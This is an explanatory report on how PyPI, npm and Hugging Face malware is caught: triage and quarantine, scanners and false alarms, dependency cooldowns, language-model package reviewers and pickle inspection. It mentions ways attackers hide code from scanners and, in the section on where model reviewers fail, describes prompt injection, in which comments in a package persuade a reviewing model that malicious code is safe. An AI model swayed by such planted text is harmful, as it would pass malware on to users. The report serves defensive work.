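PyPI receives far more code than auditors could read. In 2025, people uploaded more than 3.9 million files and created more than 130,000 projects, according to PyPI (2025). That is about 10,700 files and 360 new projects a day, and by 2026 the daily number of new projects had roughly doubled. PyPI has one full-time safety employee, Mike Fiedler, and a handful of volunteer administrators, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook.

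PyPI began a trial of its own malware scanner in 2020 but dropped it two years later because it produced an overwhelming number of false positives (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, *One Detector Fits All*, 2025). PyPI now relies mostly on outsiders to find malware.

### Reports and triage

Many malware reports come from security companies and independent researchers who regularly scan PyPI. PyPI calls the trusted ones "Observers" and lets their software submit reports directly. Anyone else with a PyPI account can report a project using a button on its page. PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) explains that only logged-in users see this button, which helps prevent abuse.

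PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) describes how an administrator then triages the report. The administrator looks at the evidence submitted and at the history of the package and its owner, often using a website that displays the package's files without installing it. If the package is malicious, the administrator usually removes it, then replies to the reporter.

PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. The slowest took four days. Users were exposed for longer than this, because these times are measured only from when somebody reported the package.

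### Quarantine and the Telnyx attack

Until August 2024, administrators mainly stopped a malicious package by deleting the whole project. They could rarely undo a deletion, so they had to be sure the package was malicious. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a milder measure that hides a project from installers and prevents its owner from changing it, but lets an administrator restore it. By the end of 2024, administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one, whose owner had broken PyPI's rules by including obfuscated code and then corrected the violation.

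Quarantine covers the entire project, because most malware on PyPI comes in new projects that contain nothing else. PyPI's staff knew that an attacker might add malware to an established project, but considered this rare and put off dealing with it. In May 2026 attackers published one malicious release each of mistralai, the Python library of the AI company Mistral, and guardrails-ai, which checks the output of language models. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) reports that PyPI quarantined both projects completely. Installers could then no longer find the clean older versions either.

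PyPI can also quarantine a project automatically, which is useful at night and on weekends. The rule its staff proposed in 2024 requires reports from either two Observers or one Observer and one ordinary user. Requiring at least one Observer prevents a crowd of fake accounts from taking down a package.

The automatic system stopped an attack in March 2026 on telnyx, a library for Telnyx's phone and messaging services. As with LiteLLM, the attackers exploited the compromise of Trivy to publish releases that stole credentials. PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 45 minutes after the upload, and the quarantine began 1 hour and 57 minutes after that. The releases were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes in total, over an hour longer than LiteLLM's. Automatic quarantine is therefore not necessarily faster than quarantine by an administrator, because it has to wait for enough reports.

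The two attacks also led PyPI to revive an old proposal. Since July 2026, it has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). Without this rule, an attacker with a stolen token could add a malicious wheel to an old version that many users have pinned. Google's *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) gives LiteLLM and Telnyx as examples of this method, but PyPI knows of no case of its use.

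Scanning companies can detect malicious releases quickly. On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's package for building AI agents, 33 minutes apart. Both contained startup hooks that stole credentials. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the total exposure at about 45 minutes. At the package's usual rate of 190,000 downloads a month, about 200 downloads would occur in that time, compared with 119,000 for the malicious LiteLLM releases in March.

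### What scanners look for

The simplest scanners apply hand-written rules. Microsoft's OSSGadget searches a package's files for suspicious text. It raises many false alarms, partly because it also searches documentation, where a mention of the download program curl is enough to trigger an alert. Datadog's GuardDog has rules that trace how data moves through a program. For example, it flags code that reads a password and then sends it over the internet. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined both tools in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* and found that two of GuardDog's 22 rules, one for misuse of install scripts and one for suspicious web addresses, produced over 90% of its detections on npm.

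Other scanners learn from examples. Montaruli and colleagues, some of whom work at the software company SAP, trained a detector on about 3,200 malicious and 3,400 harmless Python packages. For each package, it measures several hundred features, including:

- whether setup.py changes what happens during installation
- how often the code uses each of 215 sensitive functions, such as those that run commands or open network connections
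- whether these functions occur in a suspicious order, such as reading the computer's name and then contacting a server
- how many web addresses and encoded strings the package contains, and how random its text looks

The detector combines these features into a score and flags every package that scores above a threshold. Users can choose the threshold, and a lower one catches more malware but raises more false alarms.

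Scanners can also use information about a package instead of its code. PyPI automatically flags new projects whose names look like those of existing ones, and it checks for expired domains, which an attacker could buy to take over a maintainer's email address.

Finally, a scanner can run the package in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and watch what it does. Disguising the code does little to hide this behavior, because the program still has to open the file or contact the server. But a sandbox shows only what happens during the test, so it can miss a delayed payload like the one in Ultralytics. Running packages is also slower than reading them. In tests by Guo and colleagues, Packj took 17.9 seconds per package in its sandbox mode, while GuardDog took 2.6 seconds.

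Disguising malicious code works well against scanners that read code without running it. Montaruli and colleagues automatically rewrote malicious packages, encoding their strings and replacing calls such as os.system with longer equivalents. Their detector found 95% of the original packages at a 1% false positive rate, but only 24% of the disguised ones. After they added disguised packages to its training data, it found 87%. This mattered less on PyPI itself, where only about a quarter of the malicious packages they detected in late 2024 used such disguises.

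### False alarms across the registry

Montaruli and colleagues then tested the detector on 91,949 releases that appeared on PyPI over 37 days in spring 2025. They identified 216 as malicious, or about one in 425. The number of false alarms a day is roughly

harmless releases per day × false positive rate.

PyPI had about 2,480 harmless releases a day. The table shows the results at five thresholds. The last column assumes one minute to triage each alert, an estimate that Montaruli and colleagues take from earlier interviews with PyPI's maintainers.

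| Maximum false positive rate | False alarms per day | Malicious releases found | Share of alerts that are malicious | Triage per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.9 | 77 (36%) | 69% | 21 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2.2 | 92 (43%) | 53% | 33 minutes |
| 1% | 21 | 180 (83%) | 19% | 3 hours |
| 10% | 247 | 196 (91%) | 2% | 29 hours |
| 30% | 743 | 208 (96%) | 0.8% | 87 hours |

Montaruli and colleagues recommend the 0.1% setting for PyPI, where the detector found an average of 2.48 malicious releases and raised 2.18 false alarms a day. An administrator would need 33 minutes a week to review both, more than the roughly 20 minutes that maintainers said in the interviews they could spare. The false alarms alone would take 15 minutes.

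This setting also misses more than half of the malware. Moving from 0.1% to 1% adds about eight false alarms for each extra malicious release found, which seems worthwhile if PyPI can spare three hours a week. Moving from 1% to 10% adds more than 500 false alarms for each extra malicious release. At 10%, an administrator would find, on average, one malicious release in every 50 alerts, and might well stop paying attention.

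Experts have worked as fast as one minute per alert. For the npm study, three specialists each checked 7,787 suspected malicious packages, taking 287 hours between them, or about 44 seconds per check. Scanners had already flagged the lines to look at, and many of the packages were near-copies of each other. Malicious packages on PyPI are often near-copies too, and the 92 malicious releases found there at the 0.1% setting came from only 22 campaigns. A few lines hidden in a large, established library would take much longer to judge.

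The true detection rates are probably lower than the table shows. Montaruli and colleagues relied on databases of known malware and on their own checks of what their detectors flagged, so they counted any malware that everyone missed as harmless. Even counts of detected malware vary widely. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) reports that the security company ReversingLabs found 891 instances of malware on PyPI in 2025. The 216 malicious releases in 37 days would amount to about 2,100 in a year, although the two counts may use different units.

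The test also left out packages without source code, so it shows little about compiled AI libraries.

### Why a company can accept more false alarms

A company needs to scan only the packages it uses. Montaruli and colleagues ran the same detector for a large multinational software company with 584 Python dependencies. Those dependencies had 1,596 releases in the same 37 days, or 43 a day, compared with almost 2,500 a day on PyPI as a whole.

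At the threshold that had given a 10% false positive rate on PyPI, the scan raised false alarms on 46 of the company's releases, or 2.9%. That is 1.24 a day, which a security engineer could check in a few minutes. The rate may have been lower than on PyPI because established packages look less suspicious than the average upload.

Failing to detect malware is also worse for the company than a false alarm, which only delays an update. But a false alarm at PyPI could block a legitimate package for everyone who uses it, and outside researchers may still catch malware that PyPI's scanner misses.

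A team with LiteLLM's 72 packages would have even less to check. At 12 releases per package per year, it would scan 864 releases a year and get about 25 false alarms at a 2.9% rate, or 86 at 10%. Even if each took an hour to check, the total would be far less than the estimated 2,880 hours a year needed to read every change.

However, nobody attacked any of the company's packages during the trial, so it showed the cost of scanning but not the benefit. The 91% detection rate at this threshold comes from PyPI as a whole, where most malware is in new packages created to carry it. A company that uses established packages is at greater risk from a poisoned release of one of them, as happened with LiteLLM. A library like LiteLLM already opens network connections and reads credentials legitimately, so a few malicious lines may hardly change its score.

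### Comparing scanners on npm

Guo and colleagues compared 11 scanners, some in several versions, on the same set of npm packages. They collected 7,787 packages reported as malicious in earlier research and security databases. The three specialists checked these and rejected 1,367 as not malicious, which left 6,420. The harmless set consisted of 7,288 popular packages. The table shows some of the scanners that don't rely on a language model to decide whether a package is malicious.

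| Scanner | Method | Malicious packages found | Share of alerts that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | Rules, including data flow | 89.9% | 97.0% |
| GENIE | Strict rules for data flow | 46.1% | 99.8% |
| OSSGadget | Text patterns | 91.6% | 50.4% |
| Packj (reading code) | List of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 50.4% |
| Packj (sandbox) | Observed behaviour | 95.5% | 56.8% |
| SAP_XGB | Trained on examples | 83.5% | 94.5% |

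Packj caught nearly all the malware when scanning code, but it also flagged 6,234 of the 7,288 harmless packages. Harmless programs also run commands and contact servers, so a scanner that flags every function that does so is of little use. GENIE missed over half of the malware because it required much stronger evidence. One of its rules matches only code that sends at least three kinds of system information over the same web connection.

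GuardDog had the best balance of the scanners in the table, but its 97% score would not hold on a real registry, because nearly half of the packages in the test were malicious. It flagged about 180 of the harmless packages, or 2.5%. If it did equally well on PyPI, where about one release in 425 was malicious, it would raise around 60 false alarms a day, and only about 8% of its alerts would be real. Popular packages tend to trigger more false alarms, so the true figure might be somewhat better.

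The test may also have favoured GuardDog. To save time, the specialists judged each suspected package by the code GuardDog and OSSGadget had flagged, so malware that both tools missed was less likely to be in the test. On Python packages, Montaruli and colleagues found that GuardDog detected only 6.6% of the malware at a 1% false positive rate. The rules for the two languages differ, so both results could be right.

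Trained scanners can also become outdated. SAP_DT, a variant of SAP_XGB, found 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. The malware became simpler over that time. The average number of sensitive function calls per malicious package fell from 12.5 to 6.8, which made these packages look more like harmless ones.

Some of the results do not apply to PyPI. On npm, 72% of the malicious packages used install scripts, and 21% had no malicious JavaScript, only a command in an install script. Wheels have no install scripts. Of the 92 malicious PyPI releases that Montaruli and colleagues detected at the 0.1% setting, 38% had the malicious code in setup.py, 21% in \_\_init\_\_.py and 41% in other files, so a scanner that checked only the installation code would have missed most of them.

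### Dependency cooldowns

Dependency cooldowns, which make installers ignore very new releases, give scanners and administrators time to catch malicious ones. Even a one-day wait would have protected users from the attacks on LiteLLM, telnyx and agent-framework. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend at least 24 hours for npm packages, while PyPI uses three days in its examples. A week would not have been enough for the xz back door, which went unnoticed for about a month.

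In uv, the setting is `exclude-newer = "P3D"`, where P3D is standard notation for three days. It can go in the project's configuration or the user's settings. The equivalent in pip is `uploaded-prior-to = P3D`. Version 26.0 of pip accepted only a fixed date, and PyPI announced support for relative periods in 26.1. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, wants every installer to support a relative wait that users can set globally.

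PyPI also recommends setting the cooldown for the whole machine. If it is set only in one project's configuration, a developer who runs "pip install litellm" outside that project gets the newest version.

Many projects get updates through Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes new versions automatically. Since July 2025 it has offered a cooldown, which delays these updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that only 135 had adopted the cooldown by the end of April 2026, most commonly for seven days. One project had misspelled the setting, so its updates were not delayed. Defaults matter more than such choices, and in July 2026 Dependabot introduced a default three-day wait for everyone.

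The main drawback is that a cooldown also delays security fixes. While a project waits, attackers can work out the vulnerability from the fix and exploit it. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, therefore skip the wait for security updates by default. With pip or uv, the user has to know that the fix exists and override the cooldown by hand, so PyPI advises combining cooldowns with a vulnerability scanner. A fix that nobody has announced as a security update is still delayed like any other release.

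### What happens if everyone waits

The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that cooldowns work only because other people install new releases first and get hacked. It argues that if everyone waited a week, nobody would discover malware until the week was over.

In a discussion that carlana started about the essay, someone who had written an early post in favour of cooldowns replied that users who wait benefit mainly from security companies, which are paid to find malware quickly. These companies scan a release as soon as it appears, whether or not anyone has installed it. The reply's example, LiteLLM, is a poor one because McMahon discovered the March malware through a crash.

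The attack on agent-framework is a better example. Eight security companies published reports on it, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026), and a ninth, OpenSourceMalware, described finding the malicious releases. Universal cooldowns would probably not have delayed these companies much. But scanners miss some malware, and people have found several attacks, including those on Ultralytics and xz, because something went wrong on their own machines. If everyone waited to install new releases, discoveries like these would come later.

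The essay proposes that registries hold back every new release for a few days instead. During that time, scanners could check the release, anyone could see what had changed, and volunteers could test it. The registry would also notify the maintainers, who would have realised at once that they had not made the release. This would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns, and nobody would have to configure anything.

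Debian already does something similar by making new packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing version. Its security team can speed up urgent fixes. PyPI would need people to do the same, or the queue would delay security fixes for all its users. The essay suggests paying for this by charging companies for faster reviews.

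## Language models as package reviewers

A scanner with fixed rules can rarely determine what a suspicious operation is for. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, describe two Python packages, gen_wrappers and gmgeoip, that both encode data as Base64, a way of writing any data as plain text, and contact a web address. gen_wrappers fetches an image from a server on the user's own machine, while gmgeoip sends the machine's list of user accounts to an outside website. GuardDog and two other scanners flagged gen_wrappers even though it is harmless.

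A person who read both packages would see the difference, and a large language model can often detect it too, much faster and more cheaply.

### How a model reviews a package

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Providers charge by the token and limit how many a model can take in at once. This limit, the context window, is often between 200,000 and a million tokens. A large package may not fit, so most systems review packages in stages.

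First, an ordinary program selects the files the model should read. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages* (2024), a conventional scanner did this, which reduced the number of files sent to the model by 77.9% and the cost of using GPT-4 by 76.1%. Scanning whole registries requires this step. According to Nextron Systems' *From 114,000 OSS Artifacts to 100 Analyst Reviews a Day* (2026), developers publish more than 100,000 packages and extensions a day across npm, PyPI and similar services, and sending them all to a model would cost too much. The selection can also exclude malicious code. For example, a system that sent only .py files to the model would miss startup hooks like the one in LiteLLM 1.82.8.

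If a selected file is too long, the system splits it or skips it. Splitting can separate the line that reads a password from the line that sends it away, and skipping gives an attacker an obvious place to hide malicious code.

The system then asks the model for a verdict. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) uses a very short prompt that requests two numbers between 0 and 1, a rating of how malicious the file is and the model's confidence in that rating. The threshold for malware is 0.5. *MALTOTAL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer prompt with examples, which instructs the model to find sensitive operations, trace where their data comes from, judge the purpose, and return a verdict with a short explanation. The explanation can save time in triage by showing the reviewer where to look.

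Doubtful cases go to a stronger model or a person. At the defence company Helsing, a small model trained on malware checks every package, and a large model examines those it flags. If both classify a package as malicious, it goes to a security engineer. Helsing's *AI-assisted vetting of software packages* reports that smaller open models, such as Gemma 3, raised too many false alarms to be useful for the second step.

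Datadog uses a similar design to check changes to its own code. A cheap model screens every change, and a second stage investigates the suspicious ones and can look up more of the surrounding code. Datadog reports a false positive rate of 0.03%, and the tool caught every malicious commit in Datadog's collection that came from a known attack on an npm package. The company reached this rate partly by adding exceptions for patterns it knew to be safe, so the same tool might raise more false alarms on another company's code.

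Registries also have a person make the final check. OpenSourceMalware's *npm prepublication malware scanning* quotes an engineer at GitHub, which runs npm, who wrote in April 2026 that GitHub scans every package version for malware and has a human confirm each detection before acting on it.

### The same model can do well or badly

The 2024 paper introduced SocketAI, which prompts the model in three rounds. The model writes reports on the code, criticises them, and then produces a final report. With GPT-4, 99% of the packages SocketAI flagged were malicious, and it found about 95% of the malware, judging by its other published score.

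Guo and colleagues rebuilt SocketAI with a cheaper model, GPT-4.1 mini, for their comparison of npm scanners. This version found only 44.4% of the malicious packages, while IntelGuard, another system using the same model, found 93.8%. About 98% of each system's alerts were correct.

Guo and colleagues trace SocketAI's poor result to three causes. The second round told the model to challenge its own findings, so it often reversed correct ones. The model also gave real malware cautious scores that fell below the threshold. And the system read at most 20 files per package, so it missed payloads deep in the folders. IntelGuard instead splits up the files and shows the model similar pieces of known malware from a collection drawn from more than 8,000 security reports.

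Several of the same researchers built PyGuard, which applies this idea to Python. They extracted 304 behaviour patterns that distinguish malicious code from harmless code that other scanners had wrongly flagged. PyGuard gives the model the relevant patterns along with the package. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, Guo and colleagues report two false positives, compared with at least 1,927 for existing tools. PyGuard also found 219 previously unreported malicious packages on PyPI. This result is more convincing because PyPI's staff confirmed the packages, and a list of known malware could not have helped to find them.

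### CASHEWS: making large files readable

In June 2026, attackers added malware to ai-sdk-ollama, an npm package with more than 100,000 downloads a week. They stored the payload in a 4.5 MB file as a list of 1,338,787 numbers, which the program turned back into code and ran. Even at one token per number, the file would not fit in a context window of a million tokens, so a system that skipped long files would have missed the malware.

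CASHEWS is a program that shrinks such files before a model reads them. All four of its authors are affiliated with Socket, a company that scans packages for malware. It works on JavaScript, in four steps:

1. It decodes disguised text, such as Base64 strings. One layer of disguise often hides another, so it repeats this step up to 20 times.
2. It separates bundled modules. JavaScript developers often pack their own code and many libraries into one file, and CASHEWS uses the markers left by the packing tool to take them apart. It also pulls out any code hidden in strings.
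3. It keeps only the code that could affect a sensitive operation, such as sending data or running a command. If it can't do this safely, for instance because the program builds new code while running, it keeps everything.
4. It shortens long names, strings and lists, and in the longest ones it notes how much it left out.

According to Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, the fourth step alone would have given a correct verdict on ai-sdk-ollama, because a program that decodes and runs an enormous list of numbers looks suspicious whatever the numbers mean. Working out what the malware did would also require the first step.

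The researchers collected 4,884 files from npm packages, half of them malicious, and tested CASHEWS mainly on the 512 files with more than 25,000 tokens, of which 166 were malicious. They counted any file the model could not read as harmless, since a registry could not check all such files by hand. The table shows the short prompt's results with and without CASHEWS.

| Model | Files read | False negative rate | False positive rate | Token cost for 512 files |
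|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% → 100% | 36.7% → 21.1% | 1.2% → 2.9% | $1.63 → $2.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.7% → 100% | 34.9% → 19.3% | 0% → 0% | $6.26 → $12.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.7% → 100% | 34.3% → 15.7% | 0% → 0.9% | $4.67 → $9.34 |

They also tried a three-round procedure like SocketAI's. Across both procedures, the share of files read rose from 69.1–85.7% to 98.8–100%, and the false negative rate fell by up to 18.6 percentage points.

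When a file was still too long after all four steps, the system sent the model only the three extracted parts with the most sensitive operations. The system needed this fallback to cover nearly every file; without it, the short prompt covered 78.5%. The fallback also caused some misses, because the malware was sometimes in the part ranked fourth.

The paper reports a net cost saving of 34.6%, which is the reduction in the price of processing the same text after shrinking, minus the computing cost of CASHEWS. Every bill in the table still rose, because the models processed files they had previously skipped. A company that adopts CASHEWS can therefore expect better coverage but may not pay less.

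CASHEWS is worth using only on large files. With CASHEWS, GPT-5.6 Luna's false negative rate over all 4,884 files, most of them small, rose from 7.3% to 8.0% with the short prompt and from 9.5% to 13.1% with the three-round procedure. Processing took a median of 30 seconds for files over 25,000 tokens and about three minutes for those over 250,000.

### MalTotal: searching 120,000 repositories

MalTotal also cuts code down before the model analyzes it, but it works on whole projects in Python, JavaScript, Java, Go and PHP. It starts with a list of 2,147 sensitive functions built into these languages and uses a model to decide which functions from outside libraries to add. It then finds each call to a sensitive function and collects the code that leads to it, following up to three levels of function calls. The model, DeepSeek-V3, checks these excerpts for malicious code.

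The excerpts also make the verdicts more accurate. On Python packages, MalTotal found 96.9% of the malware when the model read excerpts, but 91.2% when it read the suspicious files in full. In a separate test, however, the model did badly when it saw only the exact lines involved, without the rest of their functions.

Zhao and colleagues measured the cost and time on 2,168 projects from GitHub.

| What the model reads | Tokens | Token cost per project | Time per project |
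|---|---|---|---|
| All source files | 319 million | 4.0 cents | 252 seconds |
| Files that use sensitive functions | 118 million | 1.5 cents | 124 seconds |
| Excerpts only | 19 million | 0.24 cents | 140 seconds |

Excerpts cost 94% less than full files. They take slightly longer to process than the suspicious files because MalTotal takes almost a minute per project to prepare the excerpts.

The researchers then ran MalTotal on 120,000 GitHub repositories with 7.3 million files. It flagged 1,553 repositories, which two security researchers checked independently. They found that:

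- 502 were false alarms, mostly legitimate tools for remote administration or system monitoring
- 487 described themselves as security research, penetration testing or malware collections
- 564 were malicious and previously unknown

Only 36% of MalTotal's alerts led to new malware. The false positive rate was about 0.4%, but the sample came from a list of repositories with suspicious popularity ratings, where malware is probably more common than usual, so a larger share of the alerts would be false on ordinary projects. Nobody checked the repositories that MalTotal passed, so its false negative rate in this search is unknown. The largest group of malicious repositories, 200 of them, was in C or C++, which is puzzling because the paper doesn't list either among the supported languages.

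The whole search cost $338, or about 0.28 cents per repository, counting only the tokens. Processing the repositories one at a time, at 140 seconds each, would take about 195 days, so the search needs a powerful server that can handle many at once. The human checks probably cost more than the model. If two reviewers, each paid $100 an hour, both spent one minute on every flagged repository, they would cost about $5,200 in total.

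### Thirteen models on small Python packages

*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on files from PyPI packages, using five styles of prompt and up to three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. It scored the models with F1, which combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of malware found, and has a maximum of 1.

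The models' average scores ranged from 0.40 for the smallest version of Gemma 3 to 0.99 for GPT-4.1. Most models found nearly all the malware but also flagged many harmless files. In 51% of the combinations of model, prompt and temperature, more than half of the alerts were false.

Scores depended heavily on the prompt. The average was 0.74 when the prompt only asked for a verdict and 0.23 when it also included a few worked examples, although GPT-4.1 still scored 1 with the examples. With one style of prompt, changing only the temperature raised Qwen-3 Coder's score from 0 to 1.

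Such swings are partly due to the small test. Each combination had 103 files, only 10 of them malicious, so each malicious file a model missed lowered its detection rate by 10 percentage points. The packages were also tiny, with at most 260 lines in the harmless ones and a median of 36 in the malicious ones. A model that does well on these could still fail on a library of 30,000 lines. Most of the 13 models are also well behind current ones.

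The models were much worse at explaining their verdicts. The researchers asked them which of 47 signs of malice, such as a hidden command or an encoded string, each malicious package contained. On average, the models found only 41% of the signs, and 30% of those they reported were wrong. They often mistook an ordinary download for an attempt to fetch malware. Ryan and colleagues recommend using models to pick out suspicious packages and having a person confirm every alert. That person should also read beyond the lines the model points to.

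### What it would cost to machine-read LiteLLM's dependencies

Reading LiteLLM's 72 listed packages by hand would cost an estimated $1.44 million. The price for a model is roughly

lines × tokens per line × price per token,

plus the price of its answers. In an early test by Zhao and colleagues, 50 malicious Python projects with an average of 1,772 lines came to 2.14 million tokens, or about 24 tokens per line. Ordinary code probably needs fewer, because malware often contains long encoded strings, so this is a cautious figure.

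The 72 packages have an estimated 2.16 million lines, or about 52 million tokens. The table assumes that the system sends 20,000 tokens at a time and gets a 500-token answer each time. It uses the prices that Noirot Ferrand and colleagues list, and the same number of changed lines per year as the estimate for human readers.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | First review, 72 packages | Yearly upkeep, 72 packages | First review, 255 packages |
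|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | $0.05 / $0.40 | $3 | $0.60 | $11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 / $0.28 | $8 | $1.50 | $27 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $12 | $2.40 | $42 |

Even the most expensive of these costs about 120,000 times less than human readers. SocketAI took 146 seconds per package for packages averaging about 3,000 lines. At the same rate per line, it would take 30 hours to review the 72 packages one after another, compared with 14,400 hours for people.

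The actual cost could be higher. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the three-round procedure cost eight times as much as the short prompt, which would bring the first review to about $96. A team might also want the model to read each new release in full, since changed lines can be hard to understand on their own. With 12 releases per package, this would cost about $143 a year. A model 50 times as expensive as Luna would cost about $600 for the first review. Each of these costs alone is less than a day's pay for an engineer at $100 an hour.

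Staff time remains the main expense. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the 864 releases a year and each false alarm took an hour to check, the checking would cost around $900 a year.

At these prices, model review gives a much weaker guarantee than human review was supposed to give, although human reviewers also miss a lot. Even with the improved input, the models in the CASHEWS test missed 16–21% of the malware in large files when given the short prompt. A second model could cheaply catch some of the malware the first missed, as a second human reader could, unless both models missed the same files.

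### Where model reviewers fail

Long inputs are still a problem for newer models. In *Preflight*, Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 for a verdict on evidence they had gathered about five cases, including LiteLLM 1.82.7. All five requests were too long for the model or its provider's interface, so their system used fixed rules instead. Readers could easily mistake those results for the model's judgment, because they came from the same system.

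**Disguised but harmless code** causes false alarms. Some companies obfuscate their code to protect it from copying, and others embed encoded code for technical reasons. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues describe a harmless package, @kittycad/lib, that a model flagged only because it contained code in a Base64 string. They also cite earlier research in which models consistently flagged a disguised program that just printed "Hello, World!".

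Obfuscation can also cause the opposite mistake, where a model takes suspicious code for legitimate software. In another package, DeepSeek V4 Flash mistook heavily obfuscated code for a commercial Google Ads library. After CASHEWS decoded it, the same model recognised that the code was sending licence credentials and system information to a suspicious address.

An attacker can put comments or strings in a package to persuade the model that the code is safe. CASHEWS and MalTotal are both open to this attack, called prompt injection, which human reviewers don't face. CASHEWS reduces the risk by removing comments and shortening long strings, but a short message could survive. Running a conventional scanner as well helps, because it does not follow instructions in the text. Finding such a message is also a good reason to have a person look at the package.

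These tools mostly can't review compiled code. CASHEWS skips it, and MalTotal can't trace a Python program into a C library. The $12 estimate doesn't cover compiled code either.

Running a package can reveal what its compiled parts do, and a language model can write the test programs. In Preflight, GPT-5.4 mini writes small programs that call the functions a particular project uses. The system runs them in a sandbox with the old and new versions of the package and compares the behavior. Writing nine test programs cost about 2.7 cents. A program that created a YOLO model exposed the cryptocurrency miner in Ultralytics 8.3.41, but just importing the package did not.

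A Preflight verdict applies only to the project being checked. For LiteLLM 1.82.7, Preflight gave a clean verdict to a program that used LiteLLM as a library and a malicious one to a program that ran the gateway, which contained the payload. The clean verdict was reasonable for the first program, but it was not an approval of the package. Jandali and colleagues also tested 100 harmless packages and had no false alarms.

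### What is known about current models

None of these studies measured how well the strongest models available in late 2026 review packages. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues chose cheap models because they wanted to scan a whole registry, and the most recent model Zhao and colleagues tried was Gemini 3 Pro. It did worse than the older DeepSeek-V3. On JavaScript packages, 79% of Gemini's alerts were right, compared with 93% of DeepSeek's. Zhao and colleagues had built MalTotal around DeepSeek-V3, so the prompt may have suited DeepSeek better.

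Stronger models would probably be better at following data through a long program or recognizing disguised malicious code. They can also work as agents that fetch files, decode strings and run tests, instead of judging one prepared excerpt. The FutureSearch team used Claude Code this way to investigate LiteLLM in March, but only after a crash had made them suspicious. It would be more useful to know how often such an agent finds malware in a routine update and how often it raises a false alarm.

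Testing a language model on famous attacks would not show whether it can detect new ones. A current model's training data may well include descriptions of the LiteLLM malware, for example, so the model could recognise it from memory. Zhao and colleagues found signs of this problem in older models. On Python malware published after the models' release, the detection rate fell from 96.9% to 92.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 97.0% to 91.0% for GPT-4o. A fair test would need new malware hidden in large and otherwise genuine libraries.

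## Pickle model files on Hugging Face

A pickle model file holds binary instructions instead of source code, so reviewing one is different from reviewing a package. The reviewer has to work out which functions the file would call and whether a model needs them.

Pickle files are still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found 9,544 pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), or about ten files in each. The most popular repository with pickle files came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

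Pickle files seem to be more common on Hugging Face as a whole than files in safetensors, a format that holds only weights. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports that users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle files over two recent quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files.

### Reading a pickle without loading it

PyTorch normally saves a model as a ZIP archive that contains a pickle called data.pkl along with other files. The reviewer can unpack the archive with any ZIP tool and then run `python -m pickletools data.pkl`, which lists the pickle's instructions without executing them. The pickletools module comes with Python.

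The table lists the instructions in a small pickle that only prints "hello". The pickle is a simpler version of an example in Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*.

| Instruction | What Python would do when loading the file |
|---|---|
| GLOBAL 'builtins print' | Import the function print |
| MARK | Note where the arguments begin |
| UNICODE 'hello' | Add the text "hello" as an argument |
| TUPLE | Gather the arguments into a group |
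| REDUCE | Call print with these arguments |
| STOP | Finish and return the result |

A malicious file could have the same six instructions with a different function and argument, so the reviewer needs to check both. Hugging Face's version prints a phrase and then returns the data the user expected. If it had done something invisible instead of printing, the user would have had no reason to suspect anything.

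The reviewer first searches the list for imports. The GLOBAL instruction shows the function's name on the same line. Newer pickles use STACK_GLOBAL, which takes the name from text earlier in the list, so the reviewer has to look back for it. A few rare instructions, whose names begin with EXT, identify a function by number. Python's table of these numbers is empty by default, so a model file that uses them is suspicious.

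Next, the reviewer checks what the file does with each import. REDUCE calls a function. NEWOBJ and OBJ create objects, and creating an object can also run code. BUILD restores an object's saved state and may call one of the object's methods to do so.

Finally, the reviewer compares the imports with what the model's library needs. A file of plain PyTorch weights needs only a few kinds of function, such as OrderedDict, which stores named items in order, and \_rebuild\_tensor\_v2, which reconstructs a block of numbers. PyTorch includes a list of functions deemed safe for loading weights, which the reviewer can use as a checklist. The function print isn't on the list, so the reviewer would flag even the "hello" file.

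Functions that are missing from the list can still be legitimate. Qin and colleagues give several examples:

- An Ultralytics YOLO11 model uses getattr to fetch a standard function of the part that detects objects.
- A language model uses getattr to look up fixed training settings.
- A model from the European weather centre ECMWF uses functools.partial, which fills in some of a function's arguments in advance, to set up its layers.

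One malicious model passes a string of code to eval, a function that runs it. A model doesn't need to do that to load its weights.

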